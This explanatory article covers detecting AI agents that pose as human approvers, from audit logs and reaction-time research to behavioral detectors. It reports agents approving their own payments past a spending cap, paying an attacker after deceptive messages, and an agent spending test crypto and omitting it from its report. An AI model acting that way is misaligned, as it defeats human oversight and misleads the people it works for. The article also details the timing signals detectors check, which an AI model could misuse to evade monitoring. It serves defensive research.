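# Detecting AI agents that pose as human approvers

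## Approval chains and how an AI can end up answering for a person

Detecting AI agents that pose as human approvers is a problem in computer security and AI oversight. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment account. Firms that let agents take consequential actions often add an approval gate, which holds each action until a person, the approver, consents to it. The gate is useful only if a person answers. If an AI can answer instead, the system keeps producing approvals that no person gave.

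Some researchers hope to catch AI agents that answer for a person through behavioral evidence, such as timing, typing, pointer movement, scrolling and patterns of choice, which might show who is acting. Others doubt that this will keep working, because software can imitate human timing. They want approvals to come through hardware that the agent cannot reach. The dispute starts with the path a request takes through a system and the records it leaves on the way.

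### An invoice above the limit

A firm might let its AI agent pay supplier invoices of up to $5,000 by itself. If the agent submits an $8,200 invoice to the payment service, the service holds the payment because it is over the limit and notifies a manager. The manager opens the request on a web page and clicks "approve", perhaps without reading it, and the service releases the money. This sequence of requests, identities and permissions is an approval chain, in this case a short one with only one person.

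The arrangement adapts an old accounting control. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes the usual form, in which one person makes a payment, a different person approves it, and the approval goes into an independent record. In the invoice example, the agent makes the payment and the manager still approves it. If the agent answers its own request, it is doing both jobs.

*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) is a technical standard for the notification step. It specifies a procedure in which a request starts on one device and the user logs in and consents on another. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft on agent permissions from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, suggests this procedure for agents. For example, the manager could receive a push notification in an app on their phone. They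 could then approve or refuse without exposing any credentials to the agent, but only if the agent can't access the second device or the account behind it.

With invented times, the service's records of the invoice might run like this:

| Time | Event | What the service records |
|---|---|---|
| 14:20:05 | The agent asks to pay $8,200 | The agent's identifier, the account it acts for, payee, amount, request number |
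| 14:20:06 | The service holds the payment and notifies the manager | The address or device that received the message, request number |
| 14:26:40 | Someone opens the request | The manager's account, the credential behind the session, the browser, the time |
| 14:27:01 | Someone clicks "approve" | The decision, the account, the time, perhaps an event stream |
| 14:27:02 | The service pays | Payee, amount, a reference to the approval |

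An event stream is the time-stamped record of key, pointer and scroll events that a web page receives. The response time, measured from when the request appears on the screen to when it is answered, is 21 seconds here. The six and a half minutes before that are mostly the time it took somebody to notice the message.

A service does not have to keep an event stream. The IETF draft requires an audit record to hold at least these fields: the agent, the user it acts for, the tool or resource, the action and the decision, a time and a request number, any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and later revocations. The list does not include key or pointer events. It also omits the time the request appeared on the approver's screen, so a firm could keep every required field and still be unable to work out a response time.

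### What the records leave open

None of these records is a direct observation of a person. The account entry comes closest to naming one, but it relies on a login. The US standards agency NIST defines authentication as proving "possession and control" of the authenticators tied to an account, such as a password or a security key. Any person or software that has those can log in. NIST's glossary also defines "authentication intent", the process of confirming that the claimant means to log in by requiring the user to intervene during the login. But a person can intend to log in in the morning and know nothing of an $8,200 invoice that is approved through the same open session that afternoon.

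The timestamps record when messages reached a server. The event stream is closer to behavior, but it also records only what the page received, and software that drives a browser can produce clicks and keystrokes too. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) holds that when an agent acts on a person's credential, every downstream log looks just as it would if the person had acted. That seems right for identity records, but it is disputed for event streams.

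Better logging solves some problems, but it does not show who clicked to approve an action. Zhao works through a constructed case in which an agent emails a document outside a firm and three separate systems keep logs. The authorization server, which issues permissions, records the signed-in user's approval at 10:02:11; the agent's own log records the email at 10:02:14; and the mail gateway records the delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and attachment. The agreement among the three logs is good evidence that the email sent was the one the account had approved, but it is no evidence of who clicked. Zhao's proofs assume that the account holder did, because their formal model treats an approval that an independent server records for a signed-in account as the holder's own. The paper is more cautious about a confirmation logged only by the agent's own interface, which it calls "an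 interface event attributed to an account", though that description would fit the manager's click equally well.

Larger firms have longer approval chains, and some of the links are missing from the records. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority that one party passes to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a request that goes from a coordinating agent to a sub-agent, then to an agent that retrieves data, then to a tool. Identity binding works at every step, but nothing connects the final action to the task that a human authorized. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, similarly find that existing audits often capture isolated events without consistently representing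 delegation or what the user intended. The proposals in these papers for connecting the records are useful, but a complete chain for the invoice would still lead back to a click at 14:27:01, without establishing that a person made it.

### Who might have clicked

Suppose the manager's account approved the $8,200 and an auditor later wants to know what happened. At least four different sequences of events could have produced the same log entry.

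The firm's own agent may have approved the payment using access it had been given for another purpose. Perhaps the manager had let it use a mailbox and a browser to arrange meetings, and when the payment stalled, the agent treated the approval as another obstacle to clear. This has happened in tests. In October 2026, *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, Cornell Tech and Yale) gave ten models invoices to pay from a commercial cryptocurrency wallet with a spending cap, running each model 20 times on each task. With no attacker present, nine of the ten completed the human approval step themselves in at least one run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did. It paid up to the cap and reported the remaining invoices to the user.

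One run in twenty is a low bar for inclusion among the nine, and the test covered only Circle's wallet, in a configuration that Circle has since warned its customers against. Still, nobody had told the agents to get past the cap, and their instructions were to act only on what the user asked. The rates varied a good deal between models and did not track capability. A firm whose agent has stayed within its approval gate for months therefore has little assurance about the next model it installs, or about a model that oversteps only rarely. The experiment did not test whether the agents' timing would have given them away.

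An agent's own report of its actions is also a weak safeguard. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an OpenAI research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and then left the spending out of its report.

An outsider may also have stolen the manager's account and set an AI to work in it. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI and Banks* attributes 71% of fraud incidents and losses to unauthorized parties, driven mainly by credential theft and account takeover. That figure comes from the trade outlet's own research and does not separate human thieves from AI ones, so it does not show how often an AI operates the stolen account. Speakers in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* argued that banks had built their defenses for humans and now face software that uses a customer's credentials.

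The distinction between a stolen account and an overstepping agent is not always clear, because an outsider may not need to steal anything. When Breckenridge and colleagues added deceptive messages from an attacker in a further experiment, five of the ten models both raised the spending cap and paid the attacker. In those cases, a legitimate agent used a legitimate account and credential for the attacker's purpose.

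The manager may also have given an AI assistant the login and told it to handle routine approvals. Press reports suggest that this already happens on a large scale in consumer banking. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Scoop*, that major US banks were detecting AI agents inside customer accounts. The agents generally had the customer's permission and login, although most banks require humans to log in themselves. Mills told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that in "a lot of cases" customers give a username or password to an agent that the bank has not vetted.

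The banks cannot easily tell the innocent version from the others. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to distinguish an agent with the customer's authority from one that had gone rogue. Most of this rests on unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said that the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. But several banks have blocked or restricted outside agents altogether, which fits the account because they would have less reason to do so if they could tell good agents from bad.

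Breckenridge and colleagues point out that a person might also delegate approvals for less innocent reasons, either out of laziness or to blame the agent if something goes wrong. In the invoice example, the approval gate exists because the firm wants the manager to review the invoice. A manager who leaves that review to an agent defeats the gate as thoroughly as a thief would, and already has the credentials to do it.

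Finally, the manager may have clicked in person, following an AI's recommendation to approve. Flagging this session would be a false positive because a human made the click, however little thought went into it. Whether such a click should count as a decision is a separate question.

Behavioral evidence might distinguish the manager's own click from a click by software. It is much less useful for determining whether the software exceeded its authority, was controlled by a thief or followed the manager's instructions, because the same agent driving the same browser could leave the same event stream in all three cases. To tell those cases apart, an auditor needs to know who had the credential and what the manager had agreed to.

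### How to score a detector

Here, a detector is any procedure for judging from the records of an approval whether a person or an AI gave it. To see how researchers score a detector, suppose a firm handles 10,000 approvals in a year and AI agents gave 500 of them.

| | Flagged as AI | Passed as human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent answered | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Person answered | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |

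Recall is the share of AI agents that the detector catches, here 400 of 500, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of real humans that it wrongly flags, here 190 of 9,500, or 2%. Judging how far to trust a flag also requires precision, the share of flags that are correct, here 400 of 590, or about 68%.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number. Zhao describes it as a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.73 for the table.

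Precision and F1 depend heavily on the share of approvals that come from agents. If AI agents had given only 50 of the 10,000 approvals, the same detector would catch 40 of them and wrongly flag 199 people. Recall and the false positive rate would not change, but only one flag in six would be right and F1 would drop to 0.28. A high share of agents inflates F1. In a test set that is half agents, a rule that flags every session scores 0.67. Zhao shows the effect in a benchmark for spotting AI agents with excessive permissions, where a flag-everything rule scored from 0.154 to 0.763 depending on the source of the data. An F1 score therefore means little without the share of agents in the test set and the score that flagging everything would get on it.

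Many detectors score each session by how machine-like it looks, and the firm chooses the cutoff above which to flag a session. AUC (area under the curve) measures such a detector without fixing a cutoff. It is the chance that the detector scores a random AI session higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two AI sessions score 0.9 and 0.6, and three human sessions score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The AI session scores higher in five of the six possible AI-human pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

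Unlike F1, AUC does not change with the share of agents in the test set. But it counts performance at every cutoff, including many that no firm could accept. At a false positive rate of 2%, a manager who answers 20 requests a day, five days a week, would trigger about two false alarms a week, assuming that errors fall evenly across people. A detector for an approval gate is therefore better judged by its recall at a false positive rate well below 2%.

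## What human response times look like

A detector needs an estimate of how long people take to respond, and how much their times vary, before it can treat the manager's 21 seconds as suspicious. Psychologists have measured response times since the 1860s, mostly in tasks where someone sees or hears a signal and responds at once. They have found several reliable patterns, nearly all in responses that take about a second or less. An approval can take anything from a few seconds to several days, so it is not obvious how many of these patterns apply to approvals.

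### Donders and the subtraction method

In 1850 the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz measured the speed of nerve signals by stimulating a frog's nerve at two points and comparing how soon the muscle contracted. The difference was the time the signal needed to travel from one point to the other. The Dutch physiologist F. C. Donders applied the same reasoning to mental work. Donders, in *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* (1868), reported experiments in which one person called out a vowel and a second repeated it as fast as possible. A device traced both sounds on a turning cylinder, next to the vibrations of a tuning fork that served as the clock. In the main series Donders was the one responding, in three versions of the task:

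| Task | What Donders had to do | Mean | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Repeat a vowel known in advance | 201 ms | 170.5 ms |
| b | Repeat whichever vowel came | 284 ms | 237.5 ms |
| c | Repeat one particular vowel and stay silent at the rest | 237 ms | 212.6 ms |

Task a requires only noticing a sound and making a prepared response. Task c also requires recognizing the vowel, and task b requires both recognizing it and choosing what to say. Subtracting the means gives 36 ms for recognition (237 − 201) and another 47 ms for the choice (284 − 237). Psychologists now use the term "simple reaction" for task a and "choice reaction" for task b.

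The method assumes that adding a step leaves the other steps unchanged. Donders's own results with written vowels give some reason to doubt this. Written vowels took much longer to tell apart than spoken ones in task b, but barely longer in task c. Donders explained that in task c a person could hold the one important letter in mind beforehand and check for a match. If so, task c changes how recognition works, and the subtraction no longer isolates the choice. The method is still widely used, and Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015) call it a central tenet of cognitive neuroscience in *Donders is dead*, a paper about the method's limits.

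Total response times are more useful for detection than the times of individual stages. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults aged 18 to 65 to press a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 ms on average, including about 18 ms of delay from the monitor and mouse. An individual's times varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of about 40 ms. In a companion paper, *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had nearly the same volunteers press one button for a blue P and another for a blue F or an orange letter. These responses took 550 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 162 ms.

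Subtracting one average from the other leaves 319 ms for telling the letters apart and picking a button, nearly four times the 83 ms that Donders needed for both steps with spoken vowels. Donders noticed that repeating a sound comes more naturally than giving an arbitrary signal with the left or right hand. Typical human times therefore depend a good deal on the task, and they also depend on the equipment. Averages range from 233 to 397 ms in the other large studies of simple reactions that Woods and colleagues list, and hardware alone can add as much as 100 ms.

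### The lower limit

Athletics has used reaction times to detect false starts for decades. Under Scottish Athletics' *Key Rules and Regulations* (2026), a certified starting system alerts the starter when a sprinter reacts in less than 100 ms, because someone that fast probably moved before hearing the gun. The officials then examine the reaction times and decide who, if anyone, caused the false start.

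Researchers disagree about where the false-start limit should be. In *Sprint starts and the minimum auditory reaction time*, Pain and Hibbs (2007) measured nine sprinters on starting blocks fitted with force sensors. Five averaged under 100 ms in at least one condition where guessing was against the rules, and the fastest averaged 82 ms. That athlete's times had a standard deviation of 17 ms, compared with 78 ms when guessing was allowed, so the consistently fast starts do not look like luck. In *Effects of false-start disqualification rules on response-times of elite-standard sprinters*, Brosnan, Hayes and Harrison (2017) analyzed World and European Championship starts from 1999 to 2014. They proposed raising the limit to 115 ms for men and 119 ms for women because the current limit probably misses some false starts.

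Differences in equipment may explain much of this disagreement. Pain and Hibbs looked for the first rise in force. When they instead applied a simple force threshold to a sample of their starts, the measured times increased by 26 ms on average, which would raise all five of those sub-100 ms averages above 100 ms. *Sprint start regulation in athletics*, a critical review, also attributes unreliable measurements to a lack of standardization. A limit in milliseconds therefore means little unless the device used to measure it is specified.

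An approval gate measures response times with less accurate equipment than a championship uses. *Methodological Problems With Online Concussion Testing* describes delays from USB and wireless mice, touch screens, and ordinary displays, on which an image can appear up to 17 ms before or after the time the computer records. Even with these errors, a click logged 50 ms after a request appeared is too fast for a person to have seen the request and then decided to click.

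An impossibly fast click could still be a person's. The manager might have been about to press something else when the page changed. In the bull's-eye test, Woods and colleagues accepted responses between 110 and 1,000 ms as genuine, and 3.2% fell outside that window. They suspected that some very fast responses inside it were also anticipations. An impossibly short response time is a good reason to reject the approval, because it shows that the click was not a reaction to the request, but it doesn't show who clicked. A minimum response time is also a weak test for AI agents, because a language model usually needs much longer than a tenth of a second to process a page.

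### Choosing and pointing

William Hick reported in 1952 that people take longer to respond when there are more possible signals, but that each added signal costs less than the one before. The usual formula is

RT = a + b log₂(n + 1)

Here n is the number of equally likely alternatives, a covers the time to see the signal and move, and b is the extra time for each doubling of n + 1. Going from one alternative to three adds b, as does going from three to seven. The 1 in Hick's formula allows for the possibility that no signal comes. Many later researchers leave it out, and *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* gives both versions. In 1953 Ray Hyman varied how likely each signal was and found that response time depends on this as well as on the number of signals.

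Hick took the law as evidence that the brain works like a communication channel with a fixed capacity. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* quotes the psychologist Donald Laming's objection that the theorem behind this idea depends on coding many signals together, whereas a person in a reaction experiment gets them one at a time. The effect may also depend less on the number of alternatives than it seems, because with fewer signals, each one comes up more often and more recently. When van 't Wout (2017), in *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects*, held frequency and recency constant for some of the signals, the effect shrank by about two-thirds for those signals. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites studies in which the effect disappears in well-trained people.

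Hick's law is of little use to a detector at an approval gate because an approver nearly always has two options, so n hardly changes. If b were 150 ms (an illustrative value), adding "ask for details" and "send to a colleague" to "approve" and "refuse" would lengthen the response by 0.11 seconds. A manager who uses the page every day might slow down by even less.

Fitts's law for pointing is more useful. It predicts the time to move to a target as

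MT = a + b log₂(2D/W)

where D is the distance to the middle of the target and W is its width. The logarithm is the index of difficulty, in bits. The law comes from Fitts (1954), in *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System*, where sixteen men tapped back and forth between two metal plates with a stylus. With plates two inches wide and two inches apart, a difficulty of 1 bit, each movement took 0.18 seconds. With quarter-inch plates sixteen inches apart, which is 7 bits, it took 0.73 seconds.

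Unlike continuous tapping, a click on "approve" is a single movement. Fitts and Peterson (1964), in *Information Capacity of Discrete Motor Responses*, tested six men who waited for a light and then struck a target. In their standard two-target experiment, the average movement time was 74 ms times the index of difficulty, minus 70 ms, with a correlation above 0.99 over targets from 2.6 to 7.6 bits. By that formula, moving a pointer 800 pixels to a button 100 pixels wide has a difficulty of log₂(16), or 4 bits, and would take 226 ms. Halving the button's width adds 74 ms. A mouse or trackpad would have different constants from a hand-held stylus, but a detector could estimate them from a person's earlier sessions.

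Fitts and Peterson also timed how long the men waited before moving. Each additional bit of target difficulty lengthened the wait by only about 5 ms, so the decision and the movement were largely independent. The men missed the target about one time in ten.

### Why response times are skewed

If one person does the same task a few hundred times, most of the response times bunch at the fast end, with a long tail of slow ones. Donders gave part of the reason in a note to the 1868 paper. A distraction at the moment of the signal always lengthens the response, so Donders regarded the fastest times as the purest measurements. Wandering attention can delay a response by any amount, but the body can respond only so fast.

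The ex-Gaussian distribution is a common model of this shape. In this model, each response time is the sum of two independent parts. One is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The other is exponentially distributed with mean τ and produces the tail. The sum has mean μ + τ and variance σ² + τ².

If μ = 400 ms, σ = 40 ms and τ = 150 ms, the mean is 550 ms and the standard deviation is √(40² + 150²), or about 155 ms. These are close to the 550 and 162 ms that Woods and colleagues found for their letter task. The median is lower, at about 509 ms, because a few slow responses pull the mean up.

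A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put 2.7% of responses below 250 ms, where the ex-Gaussian has practically none. It would put 0.2% above one second, compared with 1.9% for the ex-Gaussian. A detector can therefore get information from the shape of the distribution that the average doesn't provide. But it needs many responses, because only about two in a hundred from the ex-Gaussian take longer than a second.

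The ex-Gaussian is a convenient description of response times, but it isn't based on a theory of how the mind produces them. *Trial-by-trial detection of cognitive events in neural time-series* cites repeated findings that response times do not follow any of the common statistical distributions, which is why researchers have tried so many ways of breaking them into parts. The sprint study by Brosnan and colleagues used the ex-Gaussian as a detector might, fitting it to genuine competition starts to work out which times were implausibly fast.

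### The drift-diffusion model

Roger Ratcliff's drift-diffusion model, published in 1978 as a theory of memory retrieval, does offer a mechanism. It applies to quick decisions between two options. For a person who has to approve or refuse, it would work like this:

1. The person takes in the request. This takes some time but does not yet favor either answer.
2. Evidence starts to accumulate from a starting point between two boundaries, one for "approve" and one for "refuse". At each moment it moves a little toward one of them, with random noise added. The average speed of this movement is the drift rate, v, which is higher when the decision is easier.
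3. When the evidence reaches a boundary, the person has decided.
4. The hand carries out the response. The response time is the decision time plus the time for taking in the request and moving, which together make up the non-decision time.

B is the distance between the boundaries. If the starting point is halfway between them and the noise has a standard size of 1, the chance of reaching the correct boundary is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−vB)), and the mean decision time is (B ÷ 2v) × (1 − e^(−vB)) ÷ (1 + e^(−vB)). The figures below include 300 ms of non-decision time.

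| Drift rate v (per second) | Boundary separation B | Correct | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 92% | 550 ms |
| 2 | 1.6 | 96% | 669 ms |
| 1 | 1.2 | 77% | 622 ms |

The second row shows a more careful person, who waits for more evidence and so responds more slowly but makes fewer mistakes. The third row shows a harder decision, where responses are slower and less accurate. Average response time alone would not distinguish caution from difficulty, but the error rate helps separate them.

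The model also produces the skew without assuming that attention wanders. Noise sends some paths straight to a boundary while others drift back and forth for a long time, so a response can come much later than is typical but only a little earlier. The model can also represent habit. If a manager approves nearly everything, the starting point may be close to the "approve" boundary, which makes approvals fast and refusals slow. Other researchers have extended this kind of model to more than two options. In *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions*, simulated decisions of this type reproduce Hick's law.

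All of this assumes a single, fairly quick judgment based on evidence that arrives at a steady rate. In a 2008 review, Ratcliff and Gail McKoon advised using the model only for one-stage decisions with average response times of up to about 1.5 seconds. Someone who reads an invoice, looks up the supplier and rereads the amount is making several decisions, which a single drift rate can't describe.

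### From one response to the next

Response times also have patterns that appear only across many responses, and in principle a detector could use these as additional evidence.

Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Scott Brown showed in 2007 that as a task gets harder, the standard deviation of a person's response times tends to increase linearly with their mean. The two experiments by Woods and colleagues are consistent with this, although they used different tasks rather than two difficulty levels of one task. The mean was 2.4 times as high in the letter task as in the simple task, and the standard deviation was about four times as high. The pattern is less reliable for comparing people. In the letter task, the oldest group's mean was 25% higher than the youngest group's, but its standard deviation was only 18% higher. A detector that used the same ratio of standard deviation to mean for everyone would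 misclassify some honest users.

People also tend to slow down after a mistake, as Patrick Rabbitt found in choice tasks in 1966. A natural explanation is that they become more careful, which in the diffusion model means moving the boundaries apart. But in 2009 Wim Notebaert and colleagues made a task so hard that correct answers were rarer than errors, and people slowed down after the correct ones, which suggests that surprise matters more than caution. The slowing is also hard to measure because errors cluster when someone is tired or bored, so responses after errors come disproportionately from those periods. To address this, Gilles Dutilh and colleagues (2012) proposed comparing the response after each error with the one just before that error.

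The third pattern, a correlation between widely separated responses, is the most controversial. In 1995 David Gilden, Thomas Thornton and Mark Mallon asked people to reproduce the same time interval repeatedly, and found that the errors rose and fell in slow waves. Engineers call this 1/f noise, and Gilden later reported it in response times too. Wagenmakers, Simon Farrell and Ratcliff argued in 2004 that a mixture of a few processes, each with only short-range correlations, could produce nearly the same data. The dispute is about what causes the waves, so a detector could still use the correlation if it had a long enough run of responses to measure it.

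### Response times at an approval gate

The manager's account approved the $8,200 invoice 21 seconds after someone opened the request. According to the laboratory figures, choosing between two buttons takes a little over half a second and moving the pointer takes another quarter of a second, together about 4% of the 21 seconds. Measured from when the service sent the notification, nearly seven minutes earlier, they account for 0.2% of the response time.

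The rest of the time goes on noticing the message, being free to deal with it, reading it and perhaps checking something, and it varies enormously. A request that arrives during a meeting waits for the meeting to end, and one that arrives on Friday evening may wait until Monday. If a request appears in a browser tab that the manager isn't looking at, the measured response time includes the time until they return to it. Response times at an approval gate will therefore be skewed, like those in the laboratory, but the long tail will mostly reflect when the manager is available. An account that answered promptly at every hour of the day and night for a week would be odd for one person, but that inference depends on the fact that people sleep and doesn't need the ex-Gaussian.

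This variation hides the small differences that laboratory studies measure. If a manager's response times have a standard deviation of 10 seconds, a firm would need 40,000 approvals to estimate their average to within a tenth of a second (two standard errors). At 100 approvals a week, that would take nearly eight years. In the letter task, where the standard deviation is 162 ms, 11 trials would give the same precision.

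Reading speed is a better guide to response times at this scale. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading studies put the average for adults silently reading English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. A 200-word request takes about 50 seconds to read at the average rate, 40 seconds at the fast end of that range, and nearly 70 at the slow end.

If someone approves the request three seconds after it appears, they have had time to read about 12 of its 200 words. Reading all 200 would require a speed of 4,000 words a minute, so the approver did not read the request on that screen before clicking. A person can click a button in well under three seconds, and may do so out of habit, after glancing at the payee and the amount, or because a colleague has already explained the request. The response time therefore shows a failure of review, but not whether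 the approver was a hurried manager or an AI agent.

A long response time proves even less. The manager may have left the page open for 50 seconds while making coffee, and an AI agent can also take 50 seconds to answer. Reading speed therefore gives a firm a minimum time for a proper review, but not a maximum. The firm can check responses against that minimum without knowing who is at the keyboard.

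A manager approving requests comes closest to doing a laboratory task when clearing a queue of short, familiar ones one after another. The average time per request might then fall to a second or two, and patterns across responses could begin to show. Slowing after errors would still be hard to find, because an approver rarely learns within seconds that an approval was wrong. Detecting long-range correlations takes hundreds of responses without a break, and a manager who gets 20 requests a day, spread between meetings, never produces that many in a row.

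The change of setting affects pointer movement much less. Fitts and Peterson found in 1964 that the time to decide and the time to move were largely independent. A manager who has spent 50 seconds reading still has to move the pointer to the button, which takes a fraction of a second. The distance and the button's width affect that movement much as they affected the stylus in the 1964 experiments. If the service keeps an event stream, the last quarter-second before the click may be more useful for detecting who was acting than all the reading time before it.

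## The case that typing, movement and latency expose AI agents

Supporters of behavioral evidence point out that the manager moves a mouse and types by hand, so every action takes time and no two are quite the same. An AI agent sends commands to a browser. It spends most of its time working out what to do next, and the click or text can then arrive almost at once. If the service keeps an event stream, it will contain both patterns, even when the login is valid.

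This argument relies mostly on the milliseconds between keystrokes and the pointer's path to a button, both of which differed greatly between people and the agents of early 2026. It does not depend on fine patterns in response times, which a firm would struggle to measure at an approval gate.

### Chat bots, keystrokes and mouse paths

The idea is older than language models. In 2007 spam programs filled Yahoo!'s public chat rooms, and the CAPTCHA that Yahoo! added at the entrance, a puzzle meant to admit only people, did not keep them out. In 2008 Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues, in *Measurement and Classification of Humans and Bots in Internet Chat*, proposed catching them by how predictably they posted. The researchers collected 1,440 hours of logs from 21 rooms and spent about 100 hours reading them to label each user as a human or a bot. They then measured the delays between each user's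 messages and the lengths of the messages, and calculated the entropy of both:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For delays, pᵢ is the share of a user's delays that fall into time bin i. A bot that posts exactly every 40 seconds has an entropy of 0. Some of the bots picked each delay at random from 40, 64 and 88 seconds, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If a person's last 100 delays all fell into different bins, the entropy would be 6.6 bits. A related test estimated how well a user's earlier delays or message lengths predicted the next one.

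With samples of 100 messages, the tests together caught all 419 bot samples and wrongly flagged 17 of 1,713 human samples, a false positive rate of 1%. Both delay and length tests were needed. Some bots posted only in reply to people, so their timing followed that of the people around them, and the two delay tests caught just 1 and 4 of their 30 samples. But these bots built their messages from templates, and a test on the sequence of message lengths caught all 30. Other bots repeated phrases copied from people, so the length tests missed them all, but they posted on a timer and the delay tests caught every one.

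Software that looks human by one measure may still fail another, which is probably the best argument for behavioral evidence in general. The study is also useful to a firm with many records of human approvals and few or none of AI approvals, because Gianvecchio and colleagues set the cutoffs for their entropy tests from human data alone. They also trained a classifier on the wording of bots collected in August, and in November it caught only 1 of the 40 samples from the phrase-copying bots, which were new. The entropy cutoffs were also set without examples of those bots.

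An AI agent at an approval gate acts when a request arrives, like the bots that replied to people. The time of day at which it answers may therefore do little to distinguish it from a person, so a detector needs to measure something else.

Typing patterns are one possible way to detect an AI agent, though researchers developed typing measures mainly to check whether the person at a keyboard owns the account. *Keystroke Dynamics* (2023), a survey of this work, describes two basic measures. Hold time is the time between pressing a key and releasing it, and latency is the time between consecutive presses or consecutive releases. A system stores a template of the user's timings and compares later typing with it. In principle, this comparison could expose a human thief using the manager's account as well as an AI, but it can't be used when the approval is only a click.

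Later work applied these measures to software-generated typing. DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues (2023) found in *BeCAPTCHA-Type* that detectors recognized synthetic typing with high accuracy when trained on many labeled examples, but had difficulty when trained on only a few.

*BeCAPTCHA-Mouse* (Acien, Morales and colleagues, 2020) used a model of how nerves and muscles produce mouse movements to extract measurements from the pointer's path. The test used 15,000 paths, including real ones from 58 people and synthetic ones of varying realism. The method detected highly realistic synthetic movements from a single path with an average accuracy of 93%.

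This result is encouraging because an approval provides about one path, but the method is not accurate enough to use alone. If the 7% error rate were the same for people and software, a manager who answers 20 requests a day would set off about seven false alarms in a five-day week.

### Where an agent's delays come from

A language model that operates a browser works differently from the chat bots of 2007, which ran on timers and triggers. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, describe the cycle behind each action. With some detail added about how language models run, it goes like this:

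1. The agent's software gives the model the current state of the page, as text taken from the page's code, as a screenshot, or as both.
2. The model processes this input, mostly in parallel, and then writes its output one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The output may contain reasoning as well as the chosen action.
3. The software turns the output into a command, such as a click at a certain position, and sends it to the browser.
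4. The page changes, and the cycle starts again.

A rough formula for the time from one action to the next is

T = t₀ + N/r

where t₀ is the time before the first token appears, N is the number of tokens and r is the number of tokens the model writes per second. Sending the command usually adds little. Suppose that a model needs 0.8 seconds to start and then writes 300 tokens at 100 a second. These numbers are only illustrative. It acts after 0.8 + 3 = 3.8 seconds, and if it writes 100 more tokens of reasoning, it acts a second later.

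A pause of 3.8 seconds is unremarkable for a person. The differences appear when the task changes.

| Change to the approval page | Effect on a person | Effect on the agent in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The request grows from 200 words to 2,000 | Reading takes over 8 minutes instead of 50 seconds | The start takes slightly longer; writing 300 tokens still takes 3 seconds |
| The page needs three familiar clicks instead of one | Adds a second or two | Adds two cycles, or 7.6 seconds, unless one command covers all three clicks |
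| The page asks for a 50-character comment | Adds about 11 seconds of typing | Adds roughly a dozen tokens, or 0.1 seconds, plus the time the software takes to enter the text |

The reading times are based on the average speed of 238 words a minute, and the typing time is based on the speed that Wang and colleagues measured in students. In this example, the agent pauses for several seconds before a click that the manager would make without thinking, then types in a moment what takes the manager 11 seconds.

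A detector that looked only for pauses of a certain length would soon be out of date. At 200 tokens a second, the same output would take 2.3 seconds instead of 3.8, and a busy server could lengthen the delay again. The contrast between slow clicks and fast typing should last longer, because a faster model would not slow the typing. It would disappear only if someone changed how the agent enters text.

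### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, tested this view in May 2026. They built a website that recorded every key, pointer and scroll event, and gave each visitor a separate copy of it, so they knew which visitor had produced each event stream. They tested five commercial agents (OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and Manus, which Meta owns) and two open-source ones, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits. For comparison, 56 undergraduates using their own computers produced 546 human sessions.

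Each visitor either booked a flight through a form with several steps, searched a shop for keyboards under $50 and put three in the cart, or read a forum discussion and posted a summary of it. From each session the researchers calculated 50 behavioral features, such as the median time between keystrokes, the curvature of the pointer's path and the average scroll distance. They also recorded 418 features of the browser fingerprint, the set of properties a browser reports about itself and its computer, such as fonts, screen size and number of processor cores.

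They then trained a classifier to sort sessions into eight classes, one for humans and one for each of the seven agents. It scored as follows on the 20% of sessions held back for testing.

| Features | F1 |
|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.8223 |
| Behavior | 0.9994 |
| Both | 1.0000 |

The gap between 0.82 and 0.9994 mostly reflects how well the classifier told one agent from another, not how much better behavior separates people from AI. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had identical browser fingerprints when they ran on the same computer, so the classifier confused them. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the researchers caution that this was because the students all brought their own machines. An agent that runs in the manager's own browser could have a fingerprint very close to the manager's, and a detector would then have to rely almost entirely on behavior to tell them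 apart.

The typing data show why detection based on behavior worked so well. Here, the gap between keys is the time from releasing one key to pressing the next.

| Visitor | Average gap between keys | Average hold time | How text reached the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 120.4 ms | 97.5 ms | Keystrokes |
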